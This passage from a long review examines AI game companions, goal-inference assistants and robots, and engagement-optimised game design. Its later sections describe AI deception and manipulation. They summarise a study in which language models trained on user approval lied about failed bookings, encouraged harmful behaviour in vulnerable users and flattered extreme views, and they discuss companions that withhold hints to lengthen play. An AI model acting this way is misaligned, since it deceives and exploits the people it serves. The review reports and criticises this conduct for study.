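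| AssistanceZero in Minecraft | Blocks and the player's actions | Infers the house design | Its designers, with 16 people | Helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for a human expert |
| MindZero in a simulated home | The person's actions | Infers the chore | Its designers, with 12 people | Tasks finished 19.7% faster |
| Teammates in *Honor of Kings* | State of the match | Designers chose four goals for everyone | Their designers, with 30 players | Top players rated the experience 4.22 out of 5, up from 3.06 |
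| F.A.C.U.L. | Speech, labelled objects, positions | The player says it | Its developers, over 100 sessions | 87.2% of orders correct |
| PUBG Ally | Speech or typed text, match events, earlier matches | The player says it, or Ally pursues survival | Krafton, with over 1,000 playtesters | No figure released |
| Ubisoft's *Teammates* | Speech, written descriptions of objects | The player says it | Ubisoft, with selected players | No figure released |

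The laboratory studies are no more independent than the commercial ones, since in every row the people who built the system also tested it, but they made more useful comparisons. The Minecraft players, for example, also built the house without help, so Laidlaw and colleagues could measure the difference that the assistant made. F.A.C.U.L.'s 87.2 per cent has no such baseline. It measures comprehension, and a companion can understand every order without helping the player more than one with a command wheel would.

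Game companies have good commercial reasons to let players state their goals. Spoken orders work from the first day, players can tell why the companion did something, and mistakes are easy to correct. In a shooter, the list of useful goals is short. Many people in the virtual-reality puzzle study liked giving orders, so a company might gain little from a companion that guesses what they want. The case for inference is stronger in a building game, where describing a cottage the player has only partly planned could take longer than building it.

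### What company data could show

Companies could answer several questions that laboratories can't. Most of the experiments with people lasted less than an hour or two, while a commercial companion could play with the same person for months. Its records could show whether players give fewer orders as the companion learns their preferences, or stop using it once the novelty wears off. The records would also cover a wider range of players than a study of twenty university students, including beginners, experts, children, people in many countries, and people who play alone because they have no one to play with.

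A company could easily run the most useful study, which would give the companion to a random half of the players who sign up for it and make the others wait a month. Both groups would have volunteered, so a difference between them would probably come from the companion. The company could compare the groups' match results, enjoyment and time played, and report each measure separately. It could also count how often players repeat an order, cancel an action or switch the companion off. If the companion infers goals, the company could occasionally ask players what they had been trying to do and compare their answers with the companion's guesses.

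Krafton's comparisons of different models were a step in this direction, but they could only show which version of Ally people preferred. The two-week beta was also open only to people who had a suitable NVIDIA graphics card and chose to try an experimental mode, and it was short enough that curiosity could explain much of the enthusiasm.

Outsiders can check very little of this because the companies hold the match records and decide which numbers to publish and when. The companies have good reason to keep some data private, such as recordings of players' voices, but that reason does not apply to failure rates or the number of people who switched the companion off. According to AllThings.How, Ally Duo disabled replays and spectating, so a player who thought the companion had missed an obvious enemy could not check the replay.

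Carroll and colleagues released their AI cooks as research software, which allowed Gessler and colleagues to find a weakness in them years later. Ally would have been a good candidate for similar outside testing because its models ran on players' own computers, but nobody outside Krafton has been able to repeat a test since the mode closed on 1 July.

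## Does success in games carry over to assistance elsewhere?

Testers outside Krafton could have checked how well Ally helps in PUBG, but not whether its ability to help would carry over outside the game. For game assistants in general, there is good evidence that this ability carries over when only the partner or the layout changes, but much less evidence for larger changes. None of the studies below takes an assistant that learned to infer goals in a game and tests it on a household robot or on office work.

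| What changes | What usually stays the same | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | The game, its rules and the goal | Many experiments with people |
| The layout | The game, its rules and the goal | Some experiments with people |
| The game | Keyboard, mouse and written instructions | Tests of following instructions |
| From game to simulated home | A complete simulation and a set of chores | Mostly simulated people |
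| From simulation to physical robot | A few rehearsed tasks | Five to ten trials per task |
| From game to computer work | The general method | A proposal and some related experiments |

### New partners and new layouts

Researchers have often tested AI agents with new partners in *Overcooked*, and the better methods work well. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study in which 119 participants each played three four-minute rounds with different AI partners. An agent that adapts to its partner's strategy scored significantly higher than two established methods. The researchers slowed all three agents to an average player's pace, so faster play does not explain the difference.

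Coordination can be harder when the partners have to handle objects with realistic physics. *Moving Out* (2025) compares methods in such a simulation, using programs as stand-ins for people. On one map, a method designed for working with strangers completed 63 per cent of the task with familiar stand-ins and 38 per cent with new ones. A method that models recorded behaviour fell less, from 79 to 71 per cent, but on a second map it fell from 60 to 39 per cent, so using recordings did not reliably prevent a large drop with new partners.

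The best evidence that success carries over to new layouts comes from Cross-Environment Co-Play, which beat its rivals in kitchens where it had never trained. But a new kitchen keeps the same rules and controls. Luo and colleagues, in their survey of AI for games, distinguish a new map from a new mode, which can change the rewards or rules within the same game. They cite experiments with Atari games in which trained programs failed after fairly small changes of mode.

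### New games: SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays many three-dimensional games through the same screen, keyboard and mouse that a person would use. As the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, explains, it is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model that reads both text and images. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*:

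1. The model learned to imitate recordings of people playing, which came with written instructions. For some recordings, one person watched the screen and gave orders while another carried them out.
2. It also learned from a smaller set of recordings to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. The team mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would not forget its other abilities.
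3. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had kept out of this training, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and Minecraft. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. SIMA 2 completed 26 of them at least some of the time, while its predecessor managed two. The team also recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these. On their first attempts at a selection of the tasks, these recruits succeeded about 19 per cent of the time in Minecraft and 32 per cent in *ASKA*. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level, but warns against a direct comparison because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly.

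The training in games clearly mattered. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 also improved by practising in a new game, *ASKA*, where it at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually on all of them. However, a Gemini model scored the attempts, and after that much practice *ASKA* was no longer unfamiliar.

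This is good evidence that skill at acting in games carries over to new ones, but SIMA 2 received written instructions in its scored tests. It can interpret indirect wording, as when a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato and it went to the red one. But the user had stated the goal, and the tests did not require SIMA 2 to watch another player and work out how to help.

More recent agents play better, but their results are also weak evidence that they can help a player. Luo and colleagues describe four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon that defeated Minecraft's final boss from a random starting world in about 27 hours. The agents controlled the game through software commands instead of a keyboard and mouse. A companion has limited time to think because its partner is acting at the same time. In another study in the survey, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell 34.5 points to 17.6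 when the game kept running while it thought. The score of a much smaller model trained on gameplay fell only 4.4 points, to 29.5.

The survey also covers an experiment with 120 combinations of data, game worlds and model size, which suggests that skill with the controls carries over best. Models improved at using the controls early in training, and this helped them in many games. Later gains were confined to the training worlds and similar ones. Skill with a mouse may therefore be more useful for operating a spreadsheet than for controlling a robot arm.

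### Simulated homes

Researchers have tested in simulated homes whether a helper can infer an unstated goal. In the original Watch-And-Help test, the helper first watches a recording of someone doing a chore and then helps with the same chore. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the recording, so the helper has to work out the goal while the person is already working. The chores include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a fridge. The helper doesn't know which objects the person wants, how many, or where they should go.

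A neural network suggests several possible goals, and a planning program predicts what the person would do next under each. If the person does something else, the helper drops that guess. It then scores each small job e that it could do:

V(e) = w₁ p(e) × max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − w₂ L_helper − w₃ D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the remaining guesses in which the job is useful, and L is the number of steps the person or the helper would need to do it. D(e) is how much further the job would move the home from its original state. Including this term gives the helper a reason to put back things it fetched by mistake. The w's are fixed weights.

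Suppose the person has picked up two forks. The helper guesses that the person also needs two plates, but half of its guesses have the plates going on the dining table and half on the coffee table. If an action that fits the person's goal saves seven steps, handing over the plates has an expected saving of 7 steps and putting them on the dining table has one of 3.5, so the helper hands them over. This is a sensible way to help before the goal is certain, and the method beat the alternatives that Puig and colleagues tried, but they assumed that the helper can see the state of the whole apartment.

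The MindZero helper from Zhang and colleagues faced a harder version, in which it could see only part of the home and was tested in apartments it had not trained in. Its small test with people is therefore evidence of transfer to both new homes and real partners, but the participants controlled an on-screen character and did chores the researchers had assigned. In *Smart Help* (2024), the helper also has to infer which part of a chore a simulated person with a disability finds difficult, and help with that part.

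A helper can also look good only because nobody reacts to it. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested household helpers that learn someone's routine and move objects before the person needs them. Researchers had previously scored such helpers against recordings, which stay the same whatever the helper does. Patel and Chernova built a simulation in which a language model plays the resident and can accept a moved object, put it back or take it somewhere else. They also tried a scripted resident who never puts anything back and fetches the object from wherever the helper left it.

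The F1 score below, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines how often the helper's actions were right with how much of the possible help it gave. Net actions saved are the actions the resident could skip minus those taken to undo the helper's work, as a percentage of the actions the resident would have taken alone.

| Helper | F1 on recordings | F1 with reacting resident | Net actions saved, reacting resident (%) | Net actions saved, scripted resident (%) |
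|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1 | 16.6 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9 | 20.3 |
| GAP (new method) | – | 0.388 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| Helper that knows the future | – | 0.617 | 44.4 | 51.3 |

STREAK scored best on recordings, but when the resident could react, it created about 160 extra actions for every 100 the resident would normally have taken. Once it had misplaced something, the home no longer looked like its training data, so it made more mistakes. SLaTe-PRO, which Patel and Chernova had helped to develop, saved almost no actions.

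The size of the collapse depends heavily on the simulated resident, since STREAK saved 20.3 per cent of actions with the scripted one. Real people might be more or less patient than the language-model resident. Still, the collapse is a strong reason to distrust any household helper tested only on recordings. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in *Overcooked*, where planners got stuck when their model of their partner was slightly wrong.

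### Physical robots

*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that helps someone at a desk without being asked. As the person eats cereal, works on a laptop and wipes their mouth, the robot should bring and remove things at the right moments. Once per second, a model looks at recent camera images and either chooses a task or does nothing. A second model moves the arm. After each day, the first model reviews the video and revises its notes on the person's routine. The notes divide the routine into phases because the robot should respond to an empty bowl by bringing cereal before breakfast and by taking the bowl away afterwards.

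Over five days, the delay before the robot's model suggested the right task fell from about five seconds to one. When the person switched to a different routine that included vitamins, the model did worse on the first day with the old notes than with no notes. It recovered after one revision.

These figures come from recordings of one person, and the researchers decided which help was appropriate at each moment. The person could not react to a badly timed suggestion, a weakness Patel and Chernova also found in earlier work. Lee and colleagues also report that the model sometimes acted when the person briefly handled an object without meaning to use it.

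They tested the arm separately, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. It succeeded in 41 of the 60 attempts, including nine at bringing the cereal but only three at bringing the milk. If the failures are independent, the robot would complete all six tasks without a mistake in about 7 per cent of breakfasts. It would not be very useful yet even if it inferred goals perfectly.

Other studies test the move from simulation to the real world more directly, but with a known goal. *MATE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned, only from demonstrations in simulation, to fetch a bottle from wherever its partner put it down and carry it to a fixed place. It succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials and seven of ten with a real person, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Cognition to Control* (2026), a humanoid trained with simulated partners carried objects with a person. It succeeded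 in all five trials of two tasks and four of five trials of a third, while a comparison method succeeded in five, two and two trials of the same tasks. Simulated practice can evidently prepare a robot for a human partner, at least for a task it has rehearsed.

None of these robots learned to help in a commercial game, but Krafton has announced a system that comes closer. Kaser (2026) reports in *Krafton makes socially intelligent AI that understands people* that its subsidiary Ludo Robotics presented a robot control system called Ludi 0.2 at a symposium in Berkeley on 30 October. The system builds on Krafton's AI models and its work on game teammates such as Ally. Ludo says the system is better than before at interpreting people's intentions, responding to feedback and gestures, remembering context and moving smoothly.

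Kaser reports no measurements of these announced abilities. The announcement shows that Krafton thinks its work on game teammates is useful for robots. To show that this work improved the robot, Ludo would have to compare Ludi 0.2 with a similar system built without the game work.

### Computer work

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a proposal for training language models through assistance games instead of human ratings. The parts of the game would be:

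- **Actions:** the messages that the user and the assistant send.
- **State:** the conversation so far.
- **Hidden goal:** a written description of a task, which the assistant does not see.
- **Human model:** a language model told to act as a person with that task, perhaps after further training on real conversations.
- **Reward:** the verdict of another language model, which reads the task description and judges whether the conversation completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace this judge.

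An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. Suppose a user asks for a sales report and is equally likely to want a one-page summary or a full spreadsheet. The right choice earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. Guessing earns 5 points on average, while asking first earns 9. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, because an assistant that fools the simulated user would still need a good score from a judge that has access to the real task.

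The proposal is promising, but it shifts much of the difficulty to the other two models. If the simulated user answers every question patiently, the assistant may learn to ask more questions than real people will tolerate. If the judge overlooks certain errors, the assistant may learn to make them. Like the blueprint in Minecraft, a written task description also assumes that the user knew what they wanted at the start.

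Laidlaw and colleagues present transfer from games to other kinds of assistance as future work and give no results. Related experiments test parts of the idea. Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant helped without being told the whole task, and the earlier study of user simulators supports training the simulated user on real conversations. Neither study started with an assistant trained in a game. CollabBench trained a language model in games, but tested it in games too.

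SIMA 2's results are a small warning about using games to train models for office work. After its game training, the model scored 8.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15.4 per cent lower in mathematics and 19.5 per cent lower in science. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression. That seems fair for a model meant to play games, but the drop in science would probably matter to someone who wanted help with a chemistry report.

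### Clearing a kitchen counter

Almost none of the convenient assumptions from the games would hold for a robot that had to clear a kitchen counter with a dirty pan, an open bag of flour, a sheet of paper and a bottle of pills on it.

In Minecraft, the blueprint defines the finished house, but nothing similar defines "clear", which could mean making room to cook, tidying up for guests or removing only what is dirty. If someone is making room to bake, the flour should stay out. The robot's designers could list possible goals, but they might leave out the right one. They would also have to invent a score, and if they reward the robot for each object it removes, it will put away the flour even when someone is about to use it.

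The robot can't see everything that matters, either. A camera can show it the pills, but not whether someone left them out as a reminder. The right action may also change over months, for instance when a doctor adjusts the prescription. An *Overcooked* cook never has to notice such changes, because the recipe stays the same throughout the game.

Mistakes also do more harm outside games. In Minecraft, a change that is 90 per cent likely to be right is well worth making. But suppose that a robot gains 1 point for throwing away a piece of paper if it is rubbish, and loses 20 if it is a letter someone needs. If the robot is 90 per cent sure the paper is rubbish, throwing it away is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points on average. It would have to be more than 95 per cent sure to expect a gain. If moving the paper to a tray gains just as much when right and loses only 2 points when wrong, it is worth 0.9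 − 0.2 = 0.7 points.

This makes serious errors one of the easier problems to design around, because a robot can often choose an action that people can reverse. Fern and colleagues, for example, barred their kitchen assistant from pouring. Choosing reversible actions won't always prevent harm, since someone could miss a dose if a robot puts a pill bottle in the wrong cupboard.

Disagreement between people is harder to handle. If one person wants to bake and another wants the counter bare, the robot's best action would be unclear even if it had inferred both goals perfectly. The standard assistance game has one human and one reward. With two people, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count, which can't be determined by watching them cook.

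### Methods can transfer when trained skills do not

A defender of game research can reply that researchers can reuse the method to train a new helper for household chores, without expecting the game-trained one to do them. Reusing a method this way already works for game-playing programs. Luo and colleagues give the example of DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, although it had to learn each task separately.

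Goal inference has also been used in both games and household tasks. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses one method in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems and in a simulated home. The helper combines what the person does with what they say, so it can work out how many forks to bring when the instruction doesn't give a number. MindZero also worked in both a grid world and a home, but it was trained separately for each.

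Occasionally, something the program has learned carries over too. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), a program learned how objects should be arranged in a simple two-dimensional world. The reward it learned also worked for arranging a book, a notepad and a pen on a simulated desk for a left-handed person. But this was only one task, and the researchers had chosen it because the correct arrangement was the same as in the two-dimensional world.

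Patel and Chernova's household tests provide the best support for the reply. Their GAP helper keeps several guesses about the person's goal and updates them after each action, much like the assistants in the theory section. It did better than helpers that only predicted the person's next actions. One reason is that help can change a person's actions, such as how they make breakfast, without changing their goal.

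The reply is convincing about the general approach, but researchers have to replace parts of a method in each new setting, and the method works only as well as those parts. MindZero needed a different model of human behaviour in each of its two settings. A real kitchen would need its own human model, set of possible goals and measure of success, and any of these could be wrong even if the method worked perfectly in a game.

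To measure what game practice contributes, researchers could train two household helpers with the same method and the same amount of practice in homes, but give only one of them earlier practice in games. They would then need to test both with people doing their own chores, who could put things back when the helper got it wrong.

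## What happens when a companion is optimised to keep people playing

How an assistant uses its estimate of someone's goal depends on its reward, whether in a game or a home. A companion that knows a player is looking for a key can point to it, but it can also keep quiet to prolong the search, flatter the player for searching cleverly, or offer to sell a map. The inference is the same in every case, so a companion could score perfectly on a test of goal inference and still use what it infers against the player.

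*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts it as manipulation when a chatbot's output steers people toward "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". The steering matters because a good story also prolongs play.

### One inference, two objectives

Suppose, as an invented example, that a player is stuck on a puzzle and would like a hint. If the companion gives it promptly, the player gets 10 units of value from 20 minutes of play. If the companion withholds it, the player eventually works out the answer and gets 7 units from 35 minutes. The companion maximises

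Score = V + w × M

where V is the value to the player, M is the number of minutes played and w is the weight on each minute.

| Weight per minute | Score for prompt help | Score for withholding | Companion's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | Help |
| 0.1 | 12 | 10.5 | Help |
| 0.2 | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 0.3 | 16 | 17.5 | Withhold |

Withholding adds 15 minutes of play and leaves the player 3 units worse off, so the companion scores higher by withholding when 15w is more than 3, that is, when the weight w is above 0.2 per minute. The player loses more than 3 units if they had something else to do with those 15 minutes.

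Better inference can make this worse. Suppose that half of all players are patient and behave as above, while the other half give up after 10 minutes without a hint, having got 2 units of value. At a weight of 0.3, withholding the hint from an impatient player scores 2 + 3 = 5, against 16 for helping. Withholding it from everyone scores 11.25 on average, so a companion that cannot tell the two kinds of player apart helps them all. If it can tell them apart, it helps the impatient players and withholds the hint from the patient ones.

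A companion can end up withholding hints even if nobody writes a rule telling it to. A developer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the longest sessions is rewarding playing time, even without setting an explicit weight for it. Krafton could easily end up doing this if it starts charging for PUBG Ally. Laidlaw and colleagues warned about a similar gap between what the assistant is rewarded for and what the player gets when an assistant is rewarded only for its own blocks.

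### Matchmaking to stop people quitting

The best-documented precedents come from parts of games that most players never see. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, or Engagement Optimized Matchmaking, proposed a way to choose opponents for one-on-one matches at Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher. Most matchmaking programs pair players of similar skill. This one picks the pairs that make players least likely to stop playing:

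1. A skill model estimates the probability of each result, o, if player i meets player j.
2. A second model estimates c(sᵢ, o), the probability that player i stops playing after result o. Here sᵢ is the player's current state, including recent results and how often they play.
3. For each possible pair, the program calculates Σ P(o) × [c(sᵢ, o) + c(sⱼ, o)], summing over results, with each player's result seen from their own side.
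4. A standard algorithm then divides everyone who is waiting into the pairs with the lowest total.

Figures from one EA game show what such a program would do. Among players who had lost twice and then won, about 2.7 per cent stopped playing for at least a week, compared with 5.1 per cent of those who had lost three times in a row. Among players who had won twice, 3.7 per cent stopped after a third win and 4.9 per cent after a loss. When a player with two losses meets a player with two wins, their risks of stopping therefore add up to about 7.6 percentage points if the first player wins and 8.8 if the second does. The program would therefore tend to give the first player an opponent they will probably beat, and that player would see only an ordinary win.

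Chen and colleagues also showed that if a player's risk of quitting depends only on their latest result, matching by skill is optimal when a win and a loss together carry more risk than two draws. When they carry less, matching by skill is the worst possible policy.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. On average, it kept 0.7 per cent more players per round than matching by skill. This average leaves out the smallest pool, of 100 players, where the new method kept about 1 per cent fewer; including it would cut the average gain to about 0.3 per cent. They also calculate that a gain of 0.7 per cent would grow to 15 per cent over 20 matches, but they drew new players for each simulated round, so they never followed anyone through 20 matches. The same model that guided the pairing also determined which simulated players quit, which gave the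 method an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

The objective is easy to replace. Chen and colleagues note that a company could use the same framework to maximise playing time or spending.

### Difficulty that lengthens play

A second group at EA, which shared several members with the first, went further and tested its method on real players. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, describe a mobile puzzle game in which players swap coloured items to line up three or more. It has over 200 levels, which players must pass in order.

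The program tries to maximise R, the number of rounds a player can be expected to play before quitting or finishing the game. For a player on attempt t at level k,

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) R(k, t+1)

Here w is the probability of winning the round, which the program can adjust within limits, and c_W and c_L are the probabilities of quitting after a win and after a loss. The 1 counts the current round. The program starts at the end of the game and works backwards to find the best w for every level and attempt.

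R is linear in w, so the best setting is always the easiest or the hardest board allowed. In an invented example, players who don't quit play an average of 30 more rounds after winning and moving up, and 31 after losing and having to retry. If 2 per cent quit after a win and 3 per cent after a loss, a win leads to an average of 0.98 × 30 = 29.4 more rounds and a loss to 0.97 × 31 = 30.1, so the program chooses the hardest board. If 10 per cent quit after a loss, a loss leads to only 27.9 more rounds, so the program chooses the easiest board and helps the player because losing would drive them away. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly to stop the program from making the game so easy that players rush to the end.

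Xue and colleagues adjusted difficulty by changing the starting arrangement of the board. On one level, players won 75 per cent of rounds with the easiest arrangement and 15 per cent with the hardest. They wanted the adjustment to be invisible, because players who noticed it would feel less proud of winning.

The experiment compared players who got adjusted boards with players who got random ones. It ran in three phases on iPhones and Android phones, and the third phase had lasted about four months when the paper came out. Depending on the phase and the type of phone, adjusted boards increased rounds played by 4.4 to 7.9 per cent and playing time by 4.4 to 9.0 per cent. Spending did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues suspect that the extra players who stayed because of the adjusted boards rarely spend money anyway.

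This is strong evidence that a hidden adjustment can lengthen play, but the experiment didn't measure whether players enjoyed the extra time. Some of the effect was probably welcome. When the program kept recommending easier boards for a level, for example, the designers knew that the level was too hard and could fix it for everyone.

A companion could control difficulty in the same way, although neither system was a companion. It could heal the player a little later, miss a few more shots or wait before mentioning a door. Players might be even less likely to notice, since they expect an ally to make mistakes.

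### Patents, denials and present use

In October 2017, Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, received a patent on using matchmaking to encourage purchases. In *Activision patents matchmaking tech that can push players to buy upgrades*, Wawro (2017) explains that the system could match a beginner with an expert who uses an item the company is promoting, so that the beginner wants to buy it. Activision told Wawro that the patent was exploratory and that it had not put the system into any game. The patent is much weaker evidence than a test on players, because it shows only that Activision wanted to own the idea.

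EA's case is more mixed. *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters within a video game application* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2022) is an EA patent whose seven inventors include all five people who wrote the puzzle-game paper. Its abstract, reproduced in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 11,413,539*, describes predicting how long someone will play and adjusting difficulty in ways that users may be unable to detect.

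In November 2020, players sued EA, alleging that it used such technology in its *FIFA* football games to sell packs of footballers. PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* reports that the plaintiffs dropped the case after seeing technical information. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says that the technology was never in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL*, and that the company would not use it to favour anyone in online multiplayer games. This is compatible with the puzzle-game experiment, in which people played alone. The plaintiffs' decision makes EA's denial more credible, though the denial covers only some of its games.

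Engagement-based matchmaking has reached players elsewhere. In *EnMatch*, NetEase engineers Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a reinforcement-learning version in two live games. Some players cited the paper when they suspected NetEase's shooter *Marvel Rivals* of using the technique. The game's official account replied that the game does not use engagement-optimised matchmaking, PC Gamer reports.

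Researchers are still improving the method. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* models players who differ in skill and dislike losing. INFORMS, the research association that publishes the study, reports in *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) that the study's approach increased engagement by 4 to 6 per cent over matching by skill in an analysis of 5.4 million games from the chess site Lichess. INFORMS does not mention a live trial. In the model, letting people pay for an advantage also increases engagement under certain conditions, although many players hate this practice.

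### Training language models on users' approval

A talking companion can also influence how long people play through what it says. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what language models learn to say when their reward is a user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, another language model gave its replies the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that such users might give, and an algorithm made replies like the approved ones more likely. They repeated this many times in four settings:

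- **Therapy.** Users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The model learned to encourage the behaviour in users who would approve.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
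- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The booking setting is closest to a game. A companion often has information the player lacks, so it could claim to have searched a room when it had not.

Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. They then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

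A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 1,000. Training therefore favours this targeting, but a developer watching average approval would see only a small improvement, from 98 to 100 per cent.

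The researchers tried two main safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to catch.

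Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were vulnerable, their scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour.

These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because they involved no real users and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience.

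Approval is also different from continued use. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model within conversations of one or two exchanges, so it gained nothing if a user came back the next day. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. A reward for return visits could discourage false claims that win immediate approval, since a user who discovers a false booking may never return, but it could also encourage the model to make users dependent. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

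*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from chatbot users, many of whom had exchanged huge numbers of messages. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are only correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot may both talk about romance and stay longer. But a training algorithm that rewarded long conversations would favour whatever came before them, whether or not it made them longer.

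### Good help can also lengthen play

A companion that makes a game more fun should also bring players back, so longer play on its own is weak evidence that the companion is manipulating them.

The invented puzzle can show this too if the companion counts minutes over a week. Suppose players who receive the hint enjoy themselves and come back for a second 20-minute session, while players who don't receive it play once for 35 minutes. Helping promptly now produces 40 minutes of play and more value, so the companion should help however much weight it puts on time. A company that measures retention over months has less reason to stall its players than one that measures session length.

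The best evidence for this view comes from another puzzle game. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses an experiment with about 330,000 players who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. A randomly chosen group got easier boards, and the less they had played, the easier the boards were. On the first day, players in this group won 51 per cent of their rounds, compared with 37 per cent for the other players. The next day, 32 per cent of the group returned, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. Over a month, engagement rose by about 20 per cent.

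The company had expected easier boards to reduce spending, because players buy extras to get past hard levels. Players did use extras in a smaller share of rounds, but they played so many more rounds that they used more extras overall and spent more in total.

The same experiment also shows how helping players can lead them to spend money. Every 20 levels, from level 40 on, the game makes players wait five days unless they pay about $1. Players given easier boards were more likely to pay when they reached one of these waits, apparently because they were making progress and wanted to continue. The easier boards may have helped players, but the company also created the wait it charged them to skip.

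*Call of Duty* provides more evidence that fairness and retention can go together, since closer skill matching seems to have improved both for most players. In early 2024, Activision loosened skill matching for half of its players in North America. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) reports that fewer players returned within two weeks in nine of the ten skill groups, and only the best 10 per cent returned more often. Quitting mid-match increased for 80 per cent of players.

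Activision has no direct measure of fun, so it relies on signs such as how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, and surveys. It found that people report less fun when they quit more often, which gives some support for using these signs. But a company that treats playing time as a sign of fun cannot use playing time to detect a companion that lengthens play by making the game worse.

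### Telling help from manipulation

The most direct test would randomly assign players to one of two companions with the same goal-inference program but different objectives. The first would be rewarded only for giving players what they want, and the second would also be rewarded for how long they play. If the second companion's players stayed longer but got less of what they wanted, the objective would be responsible, because the companions would otherwise be identical.

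Researchers could ask players before each session what they wanted to do, such as finish a chapter, practise defending or just chat for an hour, and then record whether they did it and how long it took. In the invented puzzle, these records would show the effect of the withheld hint, since the player reaches the same answer 15 minutes later. A long, pleasant chat would not be counted as a failure if the player had come for one.

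Goals change during play, so researchers should also ask people afterwards whether they were glad they spent the time that way. The next day is probably a better time to ask than the end of the session, when the companion may have just praised them. A delayed answer can still mislead if the companion has changed what the player thinks of it. As a check, researchers could describe both companions honestly, including that one gives hints sooner and its players finish earlier, and let people choose which to keep.

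Leaving is easier to observe. Researchers could have players say they are leaving at randomly chosen moments and record how the companion responds, much as *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) did with chatbot apps. A companion can reasonably offer to save the game or mention that a fight is nearly over. It should not act hurt, ignore the goodbye or wait until then to mention nearby treasure. Comparing how long players with each companion take to leave would show whether the pressure delays them.

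The records of a companion that infers goals can also provide evidence that it withheld help. If after two minutes it estimated a 95 per cent chance that the player wanted the red key, and it had the key's location, researchers can ask why it didn't mention the key until minute 17. There may be a good reason, since many players like to solve things themselves. The evidence is clearest when the player has asked for a hint. The player's wish for a challenge can't then justify delaying the hint or making it vaguer than necessary, unless the player has told the companion to hold back.

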